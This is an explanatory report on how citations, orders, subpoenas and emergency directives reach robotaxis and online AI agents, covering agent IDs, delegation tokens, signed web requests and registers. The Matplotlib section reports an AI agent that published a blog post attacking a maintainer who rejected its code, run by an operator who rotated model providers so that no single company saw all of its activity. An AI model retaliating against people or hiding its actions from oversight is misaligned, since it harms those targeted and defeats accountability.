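# How citations, orders, subpoenas and emergency directives reach AI agents acting without a human present

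## What legal process requires, and what is missing when no human is present

Legal process is the formal act by which a public authority or court notifies, commands or summons someone. Examples include traffic tickets, court orders, subpoenas for records and a fire officer's demand to clear a street. Nearly all of it assumes a person whom an official can find, stop and hand a piece of paper. AI agents are systems that take actions to pursue a task without a human approving each step. They now drive taxis and send email, often with no person present for an official to stop or hand anything to.

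Police in San Bruno, California, had no driver to cite when they saw a driverless Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn in late September 2025. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025) dates the stop to Friday night, while Newsday (2025) dates it to early Saturday. The car pulled over and its built-in communication system connected the officers to a Waymo employee, according to KTNV's *Waymo self-driving car gets pulled over by police for an illegal U-turn*. The department explained in a news release that "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", so the officers reported what they called a "glitch" and issued no citation (The Sacramento Bee, *Driverless Car Makes Illegal U-Turn in Front of Calif. Police Officers*, 2025).

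The department's Facebook post drew more than 500 comments, many of them from people outraged that police had not ticketed the company. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol's answer, in Newsday, was that officers can ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, whereas they can leave a parking ticket with the vehicle. (Since July 2026 California officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" instead.)

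### Four kinds of process

A citation is a police officer's written allegation of a breach, which California calls a notice to appear. The officer has technically arrested the driver, who is released by signing the notice. According to Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020), the notice must contain the person's name and address, the vehicle's licence number and the offence. Anyone who signs and then wilfully fails to appear in court commits a misdemeanour, a lesser crime, whatever happens to the original charge. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 40508*, wilfully failing to pay the fine is also a misdemeanour.

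An order commands or forbids an action. A uniformed officer can give one with a hand signal, and the *2024 California Code* (Justia, 2024) makes it unlawful to wilfully disobey it. Judges usually give orders in writing, and these often remain in effect for months or years. A federal court can punish disobedience with a fine, imprisonment or both under the contempt statute, *Power of court* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2021).

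A subpoena commands a named person to testify or to produce documents, data or objects as evidence. In federal civil cases, the court's clerk or an attorney authorised to practise in that court issues it, and it must state the court and the case number. Under *Rule 45. Subpoena* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois), someone who receives a demand for documents has at most 14 days to object in writing, and a court may hold in contempt a person who disobeys without adequate excuse. A warrant, signed by a judge, allows officers to search for and seize similar material whether or not anyone cooperates.

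California has created an emergency directive specifically for driverless fleets. Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, took effect on 1 July 2026. It lets dispatchers, police officers and other first responders send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message", an instruction to keep its cars out of a defined area. It is unclear what happens to a manufacturer that ignores the message. The section bars the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from renewing or expanding a permit unless the manufacturer certifies that it staffs a telephone line, fits a voice device and gives crews access to any override controls. The certificate does not cover the geofencing duty, which is in a different subdivision. The DMV has other powers, and Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, mentions limits on fleet size, service area and speed.

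### Five steps, and the empty seat

For any kind of legal process, an official must identify the actor, deliver the demand, show that it is genuine, secure compliance and attach a consequence to refusal. With a human driver, these five things happen together so smoothly that it takes some effort to see them as separate.

In an ordinary Californian traffic stop, the patrol car shows the driver that the demand is genuine. Fleeing a police car is punishable by up to a year in county jail, but under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 2800.1* only if the car is distinctively marked, shows a red lamp and sounds its siren as reasonably necessary, and the officer inside wears a distinctive uniform. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 12951* requires the driver to present a licence on demand. An officer must take into custody an offender who offers neither a licence nor other satisfactory evidence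 of identity, a rule at issue in a California Supreme Court opinion in the online collection SCOCAL. The officer then gives the driver one copy of the notice and keeps two that the driver has signed, as Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 40504* requires. The signature proves delivery and records a promise to appear, and the officer need not release the driver without it. Breaking that promise is a new offence, and the court already has the driver's name and address.

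Some of this was present in San Bruno. When the police signalled the car to pull over, its software stopped it, roughly as a driver would have. The officers knew whose car it was and were soon speaking to a person. But they had no licence to examine and nobody to sign the notice or to arrest, so the U-turn would never come before a court.

The obstacle in San Bruno appears to have been the citation procedure more than the legal definition of who is responsible. LegalFix's *Section 38750* defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. That seems to describe Waymo, or someone who works there. The officers could in principle have looked for that person, but a notice to appear needs a signature from someone the officer has just arrested, and an employee speaking over a voice link cannot give one.

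State of mind is a further problem that a new form will not fix. The offences that back up a roadside order punish a person who *wilfully* disobeys or flees. In November 2026 a video showed a Waymo speeding past traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco and coming dangerously close to a California Highway Patrol car that was trying to break up the traffic. The robotaxi then appeared to try to pass the patrol cars, at one point using its turn signal. The Highway Patrol had not commented when Maxwell wrote, so this account rests on the video alone. If a human had been driving, an officer could have asked what they meant to do, and a court could have drawn conclusions from the answer. Waymo's engineers intended the car to behave in certain general ways, but presumably none of them had any intention about that patrol car.

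Parking tickets avoid most of these difficulties because an official can identify the company responsible, leave the ticket on the vehicle and collect the fine with nobody in the car. Maxwell, citing the news site Gazetteer SF, reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 more by mid-July 2026. The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket, and Waymo pays them through a city programme for fleets. A passer-by filmed one Waymo driving through the city with the ticket still attached. It is hard to tell whether the fines change anything from the rising count alone, because the fleet was also growing, but $115 is not much of a deterrent to a company that plans to go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months.

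### How fast is real time

People who work on this problem often want legal process to reach an agent "in real time". The phrase is useful only if it means that process arrives while someone can still change a decision because of it.

A vehicle blocking an ambulance has to move within seconds. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told a 2023 hearing that a fire can double in size in one minute (KALW, 2023). In Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, the first emergency call about a mass shooting came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance on its way there, an emergency medical commander later told city committees (The Austin Chronicle). The ambulance had to take another route. A human driver in that position sees the lights, catches a paramedic's eye and moves. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City & County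 of San Francisco, 2023), a presentation by city officials, judges eye contact, gestures and conversation on the spot to be much faster than the companies' substitutes, which included customer service lines, remote advisers and field crews. City records show that unexpected stops by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, lasted from minutes to hours.

The officials were pressing for tighter control of the companies, so they had an interest in the argument, but later events have mostly supported them. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said it had identified a pattern of such interference by driverless vehicles and demanded a solution from the manufacturers. California's section 38751 now requires that an official standing beside a car can reach a human through its voice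 device within 30 seconds. That is a great improvement on the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when emergency staff spent up to 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Stalled robotaxis also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the blackout, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. For Nicholson's fire, however, a 30-second wait would still use up half the minute before anyone gave an instruction.

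In an evacuation, the same section gives a manufacturer two minutes from receiving a geofencing message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The statute sets no deadline for the cars to finish leaving, although Maxwell describes the rule as two minutes to clear the area.

Online, there is usually more time to respond. If an anonymous account threatens a killing that evening, police have hours to find out who is behind it. A lawyer who wants an agent's activity log for a lawsuit can wait days, and the rule on subpoenas allows two weeks for objections. The lawyer's procedure would be too slow to help the police, and a hotline built for ambulances would be a poor place to argue about whether a log is privileged.

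### Who can answer for an agent

Legal process cannot bind an AI agent itself, because the agent lacks legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Humans and companies have it, but AI systems currently do not. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes this as the position under current US law and adds that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed statutes to keep it that way. Under English law, too, an AI system cannot be legally responsible for harm, though people and businesses can be, according to a UK Jurisdiction Taskforce statement summarised by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

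The arrangement has critics. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has warned of "liability gaps" in which no person answers for what an AI system did. In the passages quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025), the Commission treats legal personality as an option for more advanced AI systems and perhaps not for current ones. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that advanced agents should be able to own property and make contracts so that the legal system can hold them accountable, since an agent with assets and goals would have something to lose by breaking the law. AI Frontiers concedes, however, that personhood might let the companies behind an agent escape responsibility, or help a rogue agent gain wealth and power. The dispute has limited bearing on the problems in San Bruno and Austin, because even if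 the robotaxi in Austin had owned property, the ambulance crew would still have needed someone to move the vehicle.

So process has to reach a person, either through the agent or around it. An officer who speaks into a robotaxi's voice device is going through it. A dispatcher who rings the company is going around it. The possible recipients are these:

- The manufacturer builds the agent. For vehicles, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's current rules, also counts a firm that installs autonomous technology in someone else's car.
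- The operator runs the agent and can change or stop what it does. For robotaxis this is often the manufacturer again.
- The user sets the task. A robotaxi's passenger may summon the car and enter a destination but, under the DMV's definition, has no role in operating it.
- The model provider supplies the AI model on which an online agent depends.
- The host owns the computers on which the agent runs.

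An officer who reaches the operator may not reach someone who can drive the car. The California DMV rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle remotely in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives it information, advice or a revised goal but does no driving. If an officer says "back up ten feet, now", a remote driver can do it directly, while a remote assistant can only set the goal and wait for the software to work out the manoeuvre. Under section 38751, whoever answers the officer, in either role, must be able to immobilise the car, let the officer move it or make it move as the officer directs. An assistant who merely advises the software is still not a driver whom an officer could ticket, because the rules define a "driver" as a natural person who drives or physically controls the vehicle while it is not in autonomous mode.

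A robotaxi has a number plate, a permit and a company that must answer the telephone. Suppose instead that a personal agent buys things and sends email through its user's accounts while the user sleeps. At two in the morning in California, it buys a batch of handbags and emails several hundred people in Britain to resell them. It is ten o'clock in London, where the brand's owner believes the bags are counterfeit and persuades a judge to order the sender to stop. The emails carry the user's name, and nothing in them shows that software wrote them, though researchers have proposed "agent IDs" that would. The order is emailed to an inbox that the agent reads all night and the user opens at seven. It comes without a red lamp or uniform, and a fraudster could send an identical document, so an agent that obeyed every message claiming to come from a court would be easy to sabotage. The host could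 shut the agent down within minutes, and the model provider could cut off its access to the model, but the brand's owner does not know who they are, and section 38751 does not require them to answer the telephone. If the emails continue until morning, any penalty for contempt would presumably fall on the user, who could fairly reply that nobody had told them about the order.

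## Identifying an agent and the party behind it

Most proposals for identifying AI agents work like licence plates. Anyone can read a plate, but only the authority that keeps the register, and the officials it gives access to, can link it to a name and address. This lets the police find drivers who remain anonymous to other motorists. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison explicitly.

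License plates also work partly because cars are hard to hide and a car without a plate stands out, so police can stop it for that alone. Drones are easier to hide, and an unmarked one is harder to notice. An online agent has no body for police to see or stop.

### Drones and the "digital license plate"

Nobody can read an identification plate on a drone a hundred metres up, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, generally requires drones to identify themselves by radio under its Remote ID rule (Part 89 of the federal aviation regulations). According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a drone with built-in equipment must be able to send its serial number or a "session ID", its own position, and the latitude, longitude and altitude of the control station. Other drones can carry an add-on module, which sends the module's serial number, according to eCFR's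 *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules*. eCFR also states that a drone with built-in equipment must transmit from takeoff to shutdown, and that the person at the controls must land as soon as practicable if the broadcast stops.

For legal process, the control station's position is probably the most valuable item. It lets an officer with a receiver walk over to whoever is holding the controller while the drone is still in the air, without knowing their name. None of the proposals for online agents can do this, since they lead at best to an account holder.

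The serial number is less useful to an officer at the scene, because only the FAA's registration records connect it to a person. GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that the tribal, state and local police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was building an interface for police to look up registrations, but had no plan or timeline for releasing it. Police also need equipment to read the signal, because the final rule, FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), dropped an earlier idea of reporting over a network, and drones instead broadcast their details to nearby receivers by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. GAO noted in a separate article that local forces may lack this equipment, and described locating the operator as one of the biggest challenges for police dealing with unauthorised drones.

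Access has improved slowly since then. By January 2026 the FAA could show GAO a working interface called DiSCVR, which gives authorised users a drone's registration, compliance and flight authorisation. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security can use it, but the Department of Justice opted out and has no direct access. The FAA demonstrated a look-up tool to local and state police at a conference in March 2026, while GAO still listed a separate Homeland Security app, due in August 2025, as unfinished. About five years passed between the rule that made drones identify themselves and a tool that tells some of the police who owns them. The look-up will probably be the slow part of an ID system for software too.

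### What an agent ID attaches to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an online agent's ID refer to an "instance", which is roughly one chat session or one running agent, with its own user and history. Naming the model is too coarse because enormous numbers of people use the same one, and naming the user doesn't show which agent has gone wrong if that user is running a dozen. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because an attacker has hijacked one of them.

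Chan and colleagues propose an ID with two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are any other information a stranger might need. They tentatively suggest including the system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. They would add information identifying the user only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system connects to critical infrastructure.

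The deployer, the company that runs agents for users, is the natural issuer of an ID. It can generate a new identifier whenever someone opens a session and send it with each request the agent makes to an outside service. The recipient has to check that nobody altered the ID on the way, that the supposed issuer really issued it, and that another agent has not copied it. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and a digital signature protects against forgery. Copying is harder to prevent. The suggested solution is to bind the ID cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs, as the existing C2PA standard does for claims about where content came from. These measures don't ensure that the issuer is honest or the attributes are accurate, and Chan and colleagues leave both problems aside.

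Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical scam in which a user sets up an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents, possibly with several different deployers, to do the calling. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, perhaps with a warrant for their logs, and follow the links from each sub-agent back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues say IDs would mainly save time, because police could already ask internet providers to trace the callers' network addresses. That seems right, though time can matter a great deal when an agent is still making calls.

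An instance's ID does not by itself identify a person. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues adds "identity binding", which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. More than one party can be bound to the same agent. A workplace agent, for example, might be bound to the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews what it does and the company that employs them both.

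Some people have good reasons not to be identified, such as an employee who uses an agent to publish evidence of their employer's wrongdoing. Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity could hinder whistleblowing, discourage unusual ideas and put people in physical danger, but they argue that an identity can be bound to an agent without being made public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone needs it for legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Everyone else would learn only that a real person is accountable for the agent.

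This addresses the worry about casual exposure well, but it moves the risk to the intermediary, whose database thieves could steal and governments could demand. It also leaves open the hardest question, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, which is who may ask for a name and on what conditions. If a whistleblower's name comes out only by court order, a curious employer can't simply look it up, but the employer's lawyers may still get it if courts grant such orders readily. A long-lasting pseudonym also offers limited protection. Chan and colleagues compare a long-lived agent ID to the cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites, since anyone who records the ID in enough places can build up a picture of the user.

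### Tying an agent to a user's permission

The recipient of a message may know which agent sent it, and whose agent it is, without knowing whether the user allowed the agent to send it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove that permission as well. The proposal builds on two widely used protocols. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another, such as by letting a calendar app read their airline bookings. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is, through an identity provider such as Google.

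In this scheme the user logs in to the identity provider, registers the agent there, and signs a permission for it. The agent can then present three digital tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from the identity provider and is the same as in an ordinary login.
- The agent's ID token describes the agent, and could hold an ID of the kind Chan and colleagues propose.
- The delegation token carries the user's digital signature. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by including a hash of each (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original). It can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it.

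A website that trusts the identity provider can check all this automatically. If someone copies the delegation token and attaches it to another agent, the fingerprints will not match.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a related proposal, includes a complete example that puts much of this information in a single token. The token names the provider (OpenAI), the model (GPT-4), the instance ("agent_instance_789") and the user on whose behalf it acts ("user_456"). It gives the purpose as managing email and expires after 24 hours. The listed capabilities are reading email, drafting email and viewing a calendar, but not sending email. If the agent that spent the night emailing strangers in Britain about counterfeit handbags had carried this token, a mail service that enforced it would have blocked the emails, and the user would have found several hundred unsent drafts at seven.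 The token also keeps the user's identity reasonably private, since the identity provider can tell who "user_456" is but outsiders can't.

South and colleagues also see a legal benefit in signed permissions. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for what their agent did if it reasonably looked authorised, even if they never authorised it. The doctrine developed around human agents, and it is unclear how it will adapt to software. A signed record of what the user permitted would leave less to argue about appearances, and could help either side. A user whose token excluded purchases would have a stronger defence than one who only says they never meant the agent to buy anything, but signing a broad permission would weaken a user's defence.

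The chain identifies the user only as reliably as the login at its start. South and colleagues allow the user's identity to rest on just an email account, which anyone can open under a false name. They also concede that an identity provider involved in every transaction could track what a person's agents do across the web. There are two remedies, though both add complexity. One is to give each website a different pseudonym for the same user. The other is to let the user hold signed credentials and show only the part that a website needs, without going back to the provider each time.

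*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, says that OAuth assumes a human who consents on the spot and a single step from one service to another. Agents, however, act long after anyone consented and pass work along a chain of services. If developers use OAuth without modifying it, an agent ends up either reusing its user's own token, so that the website cannot tell the two apart, or holding a credential that grants far too much access. The review found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable record of the whole chain of delegation.

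### Signing web requests

Web Bot Auth, the proposal closest to everyday use, requires much less of everyone. It is a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), its current specification, is a working-group draft from September 2026. Its two editors work for Cloudflare and Google.

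At present a website recognises an automated visitor mainly by its network address and by the "User-Agent" line in which the visitor names its own software. Anyone can fake the name, and addresses rented from a cloud company say little about who is renting them. The draft replaces both with a signature, which works like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private one and publishes the public one in a "key directory", by default at a fixed address on its own web domain.
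2. Each time the agent requests a page, it signs parts of the request with the private key. It adds three headers (lines of technical information that accompany a request). They hold the signature, a list of what it covers with the times at which it was created and expires, and the web address of the directory.
3. The website fetches the directory, finds the matching public key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later visits.

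The website gets a web address that it can log, limit or block, and can be confident that the holder of the key published there signed the request. According to the draft, a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The draft also advises against giving individual people their own keys, because websites could use the keys to track them. A key will usually stand for a company or a service, so thousands of customers' agents may well sign with the same one. An operator that wants to identify itself more fully can publish a "Signature Agent Card" describing its identity, its purpose and how often it expects to send requests, though there is no indication that anyone would check the description. A separate draft on the IETF (2026) site sets out the card's format.

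A website that can recognise an agent can also block it. This is a serious commercial concern because large platforms run their own agents and may not welcome others, as Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent suggests. It also gives agents a reason not to identify themselves, since one that signs its requests is the easiest to block, while one that poses as a person using Chrome gets in. Meunier and Major leave the decision to block agents to each website, but insist that a missing signature is not evidence of anything and that their protocol gives a site no grounds to treat unsigned visitors differently. Chan and colleagues would instead encourage agents to use a dedicated channel by offering them faster service and higher limits than they would get by imitating a human.

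### A trace from the log to the user

Suppose the handbag agent also posts 300 listings on a British resale site between two and four in the morning, and its operator, an agent company, signs its requests. When the site's staff arrive, they find the listings and, in the server log, the headers that came with each one. The signatures match a key in the directory on the operator's domain, so the staff send the operator the key's identifier and the times of the requests. The operator searches its records for a customer whose agent was posting to that site at those times, finds one, and stops the agent.

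An instance ID would have made the agent easier to find. Without one, the operator must match requests by time and page, and a large operator might have hundreds of agents on the same site at once. The operator can stop the agent, which is the urgent part, without telling the site who the customer is. If the site or the brand's owner wants the customer's name and the operator will not give it, they will need a subpoena or a court order.

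Even in this favorable case, the signature is limited as evidence. The draft does not require an agent to sign the body of a request, which would contain the text of a listing. A minimal signature covers only the name of the website, so anyone who captured one request could reuse its signature on the same site, with different content, until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. An operator accused of posting counterfeit goods could therefore truthfully say that its signature does not prove what the listing said. Agents can also sign a digest of the body, and marketplaces and banks would be sensible to require it. Operators are also supposed to replace their keys and delete the old ones, so a site that waits six weeks to investigate may be unable to check the signature unless it saved a copy of the key.

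Unsigned requests are much harder to trace. The site has a network address and whatever name the software supplied. The address may lead to a cloud company or home internet provider that could have a customer's details, but addresses change and several people can share one. Most ordinary web traffic is also unsigned, so the site cannot even be sure that an agent made the requests.

Sometimes the signature is valid but the key is anonymous. Someone registered the domain last week, the directory holds only a key, and emails go unanswered. The staff can tell that all 300 listings came from the same source and can block it, but they do not know who operates it. The operator can also abandon the domain and set up another, which Meunier and Major say their protocol does not try to prevent. To identify the operator, the site would have to approach the domain's registrar or hosting company, probably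 with a court order.

When a user self-hosts an agent, for example by downloading an open model and running it on a home computer, there is no deployer with account records and no model provider that could cut off access. The agent can still be traced if the user signs its requests with a key on their own domain, and the trace is shorter because the operator and the user are the same person. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service to issue IDs to such users, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automated security certificates for websites. The service would work only for users who were willing to be identified.

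### Six days without an owner

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, had to look for the owner of a self-hosted agent. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun had submitted a small improvement to the code, and Shambaugh saw that it was AI-generated and closed the submission. The programmer Willison (2026) recounted on 12 February that the agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

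Shambaugh learned a good deal about the agent but very little about its owner. With a reader's help, he reconstructed its GitHub activity and reported in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in. This was decent evidence that software was doing the work, but it did not point to any person, and he called the agent "untraceable". He asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if they liked, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This was an informal version of the signature check, since only someone who controlled the accounts could have passed it.

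The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack appeared. The Shamblog published the operator's explanation, which described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, inside an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator said they had supervised it with messages of five to ten words and had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand.

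Nobody can verify this. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without instruction, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent, only a human pretending to be one. The difference matters for blame but hardly affects anyone trying to deliver a complaint or a court order, because in all three cases there was one person to find and no way to find them except to ask in public and hope for a reply. Six days also understates the difficulty, since the wait ended only when the operator chose to end it, and they still gave no name.

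The proposals for IDs probably wouldn't have done much here unless GitHub had enforced them. IDs issued by the model companies would each have covered only part of the agent's activity, and a signature on its web requests would have led to a key belonging to the same anonymous person. GitHub was much better placed to reach the operator, because the agent's code, comments and blog posts all went through its account there. If GitHub had required a verified human contact for every automated account, it could have forwarded Shambaugh's complaint on the first day without revealing the operator's name. The drawback is that every hobbyist with a harmless bot would also have to identify themselves. Shambaugh wants rules on identification and traceability that platforms would have to enforce. Yet when he found clues to the operator's location, he kept them to himself because he did not want a witch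 hunt, and that risk is a strong argument for keeping any register of operators confidential.

### Registers, and the people who stay off them

No government seems to be running a general register of AI agents yet, and it is not obvious what one would contain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes 30 widely used agents under six headings, including legal matters, safety and how the agent interacts with other systems. It lists basic questions that lack clear answers, including who develops the most impactful agents and where people are using them. A register of agents in use would be much larger than this index, because it would need an entry for each operator, if not for each instance.

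The US government's technical work is at an early stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify agents, audit them and ensure that nobody can later deny an agent's action. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would look at tracing an action to the agent's own identity and from there to the human who delegated the authority, a path the Shambaugh case lacked. It would adapt existing standards such as OAuth rather than invent new ones. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting that feedback and its next steps on 10 November in a conference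 talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

Congress has more ambitious drafts before it. The AI AGENT Act, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) outlined in June, would set up a register of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Registered agents would have to act in the user's best interest and make clear to websites that they had valid authorisation, and in return would get guaranteed access to certain large platforms. This addresses the fear that competitors will be blocked better than the technical proposals do, because it gives an honest agent a reason to identify itself. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the bill has special rules for agents affiliated with a platform, lets the FTC count penalties per user, and gives NIST a role in finding protocols to verify an agent's identity and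 registration status. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would require a record of who built each agent and tamper-proof logs of what it did, according to the vendor Enterprise DNA, which has an interest in persuading companies that they need to prepare.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-tier scheme intended to work without a government mandate. The lowest tier gives an agent a unique identifier that makes it visible to the legal system. The next adds legal protections to attract volunteers, and the top tier requires a surety bond, which is money pledged in advance against harm the agent may do. The bond might be more useful than the identifier to someone the agent has harmed, because it could provide payment even if the person behind the agent had vanished.

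Registration may not make an agent trustworthy, though. Under Warner's draft, certification by a recognised body would create a presumption that an agent complies with the law, but TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, is a discouraging precedent. Chan and colleagues note that it often carried out no checks. Research from 2009 found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because sites with something to hide had the most to gain from the seal.

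Fraudsters have no reason to register, and if only law-abiding people do, a register mostly helps the police find people they could have reached by email. The usual reply is that services should turn unidentified agents away. A scammer's agent can go without an ID, but it still needs a telephone company to place its calls and a bank to move the money, and those companies could require one. Refusing service works better than a fine because it does not depend on catching the scammer.

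It does depend on telling agents from people, which is getting difficult. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out, are unreliable. A site that demanded IDs from everything that looked automated would miss the agents that best imitate people, lock out some humans, and block many ordinary programs that have never had an ID. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited experiments, in places where an agent can do real damage, such as large financial transactions and services for contacting people. Elsewhere they would let agents without IDs in, and at most slow them down. This seems sensible. A bank already checks its customers' identities, so it learns little more about them by asking whose agent is making a large transfer, whereas a discussion forum that asked the same question would take away anonymity that many of its members value.

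Strict requirements also give criminals a reason to steal or borrow someone else's ID. An owner may hesitate to lend one, because the borrower could ruin its reputation. Theft is more worrying, because Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key quickly. The operator can delete the key from the directory, but a website that saved a copy will go on accepting it until the copy expires. During that time, a trace will lead to the key's owner instead of the thief, and the owner may not have the money or expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to rely on an ID as their only evidence, and a court would be wise to ask how an ID could have been stolen before penalising someone based on it.

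## Reaching a human who controls the vehicle

The company behind a robotaxi is usually easy to identify, but reaching an employee who can see what the car is doing and make it do something else is harder. It is much harder when hundreds of cars need help at once.

### Telephone, voice link and technician

An official can reach a robotaxi company by telephone, through the car itself, or by waiting for the company to send someone.

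The California DMV rules require each manufacturer to publish a first responder interaction plan, which describes how police and fire crews can contact, stop and move its cars. The plan must include a telephone number reserved for emergency officials, who can call it from anywhere. When a dispatcher hears that a robotaxi is blocking a junction, they must work out whose car it is, call that company's number and give the location. The employee who answers finds the car on a screen, checks why it has stopped, and then gets it moving, shuts it down or arranges for someone to collect it.

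The two-way voice link is for an officer standing beside the car. The officer doesn't have to look up a number, and the employee who answers should know at once which car the call is about. But a dispatcher across town can't use the link, and it presumably depends on the car's own connection, which may be what failed.

If remote staff cannot get the car moving, the company sends a technician to drive it away or has it towed. Waymo's US-based Emergency Response Team responds to collisions, deals with the police and coordinates towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). From July 2028, a new state law, SB 1246, will require companies to send a technician when emergency officials ask for one, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Until then, whoever is nearest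 may have to move the car. In August 2025, a driverless car was stranded close to a grass fire near Redwood City, and a Highway Patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get in and move it, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

### The 30-second rule

California's section 38751, in force since 1 July 2026, sets the same 30-second limit for the emergency line as for the voice link. Manufacturers must keep the line open whenever one of their driverless cars is on a public road, at no cost to public agencies, and must have enough staff to answer in time. The April 2024 draft of the bill set a time limit only for the voice link, judging by the summary in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024).

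The rule requires a person with "situational awareness" to answer, so a recorded greeting does not satisfy it. The statute, in FindLaw's text, requires awareness "of all autonomous vehicles on public roads", which, read literally, nobody could have. The DMV's version requires awareness only of the vehicle in question. The DMV's definitions do not include the phrase, but manufacturers must describe what information their remote assistants receive, such as camera feeds and the car's speed, and how it helps them understand the situation. A sensible test would be whether the employee can tell, without asking the officer, where the car is, what is around it and why it has stopped.

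"Picked up" may leave a loophole. An employee could answer after ten seconds and then put the caller on hold for ten minutes, and the company could argue that it had complied. The DMV would probably disagree, but it would have been easier to measure the time from the officer's request until somebody begins to act.

The California DMV is much stricter about remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance, than about remote assistants, who only advise the software. Under section 227.38, a remote driver needs a DMV permit and must have held a valid driving licence for the previous three years. The driver can have at most one violation point, must not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone, and must not have been convicted of drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. Section 227.40 requires a remote assistant to hold a valid driving licence but doesn't specify which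 country must have issued it.

The training rules for both kinds of staff are nearly identical. They must learn about the driving software, the tools they will use and when to pass a problem to someone else. The company then certifies each person for particular tasks or types of request, and must keep a current list of who can handle what. During a traffic stop, both kinds of staff must obey police commands and may not move the car unless an officer directs them to. The California DMV applies these standards to commercial services as well as test vehicles.

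### The blackout of 20 December 2025

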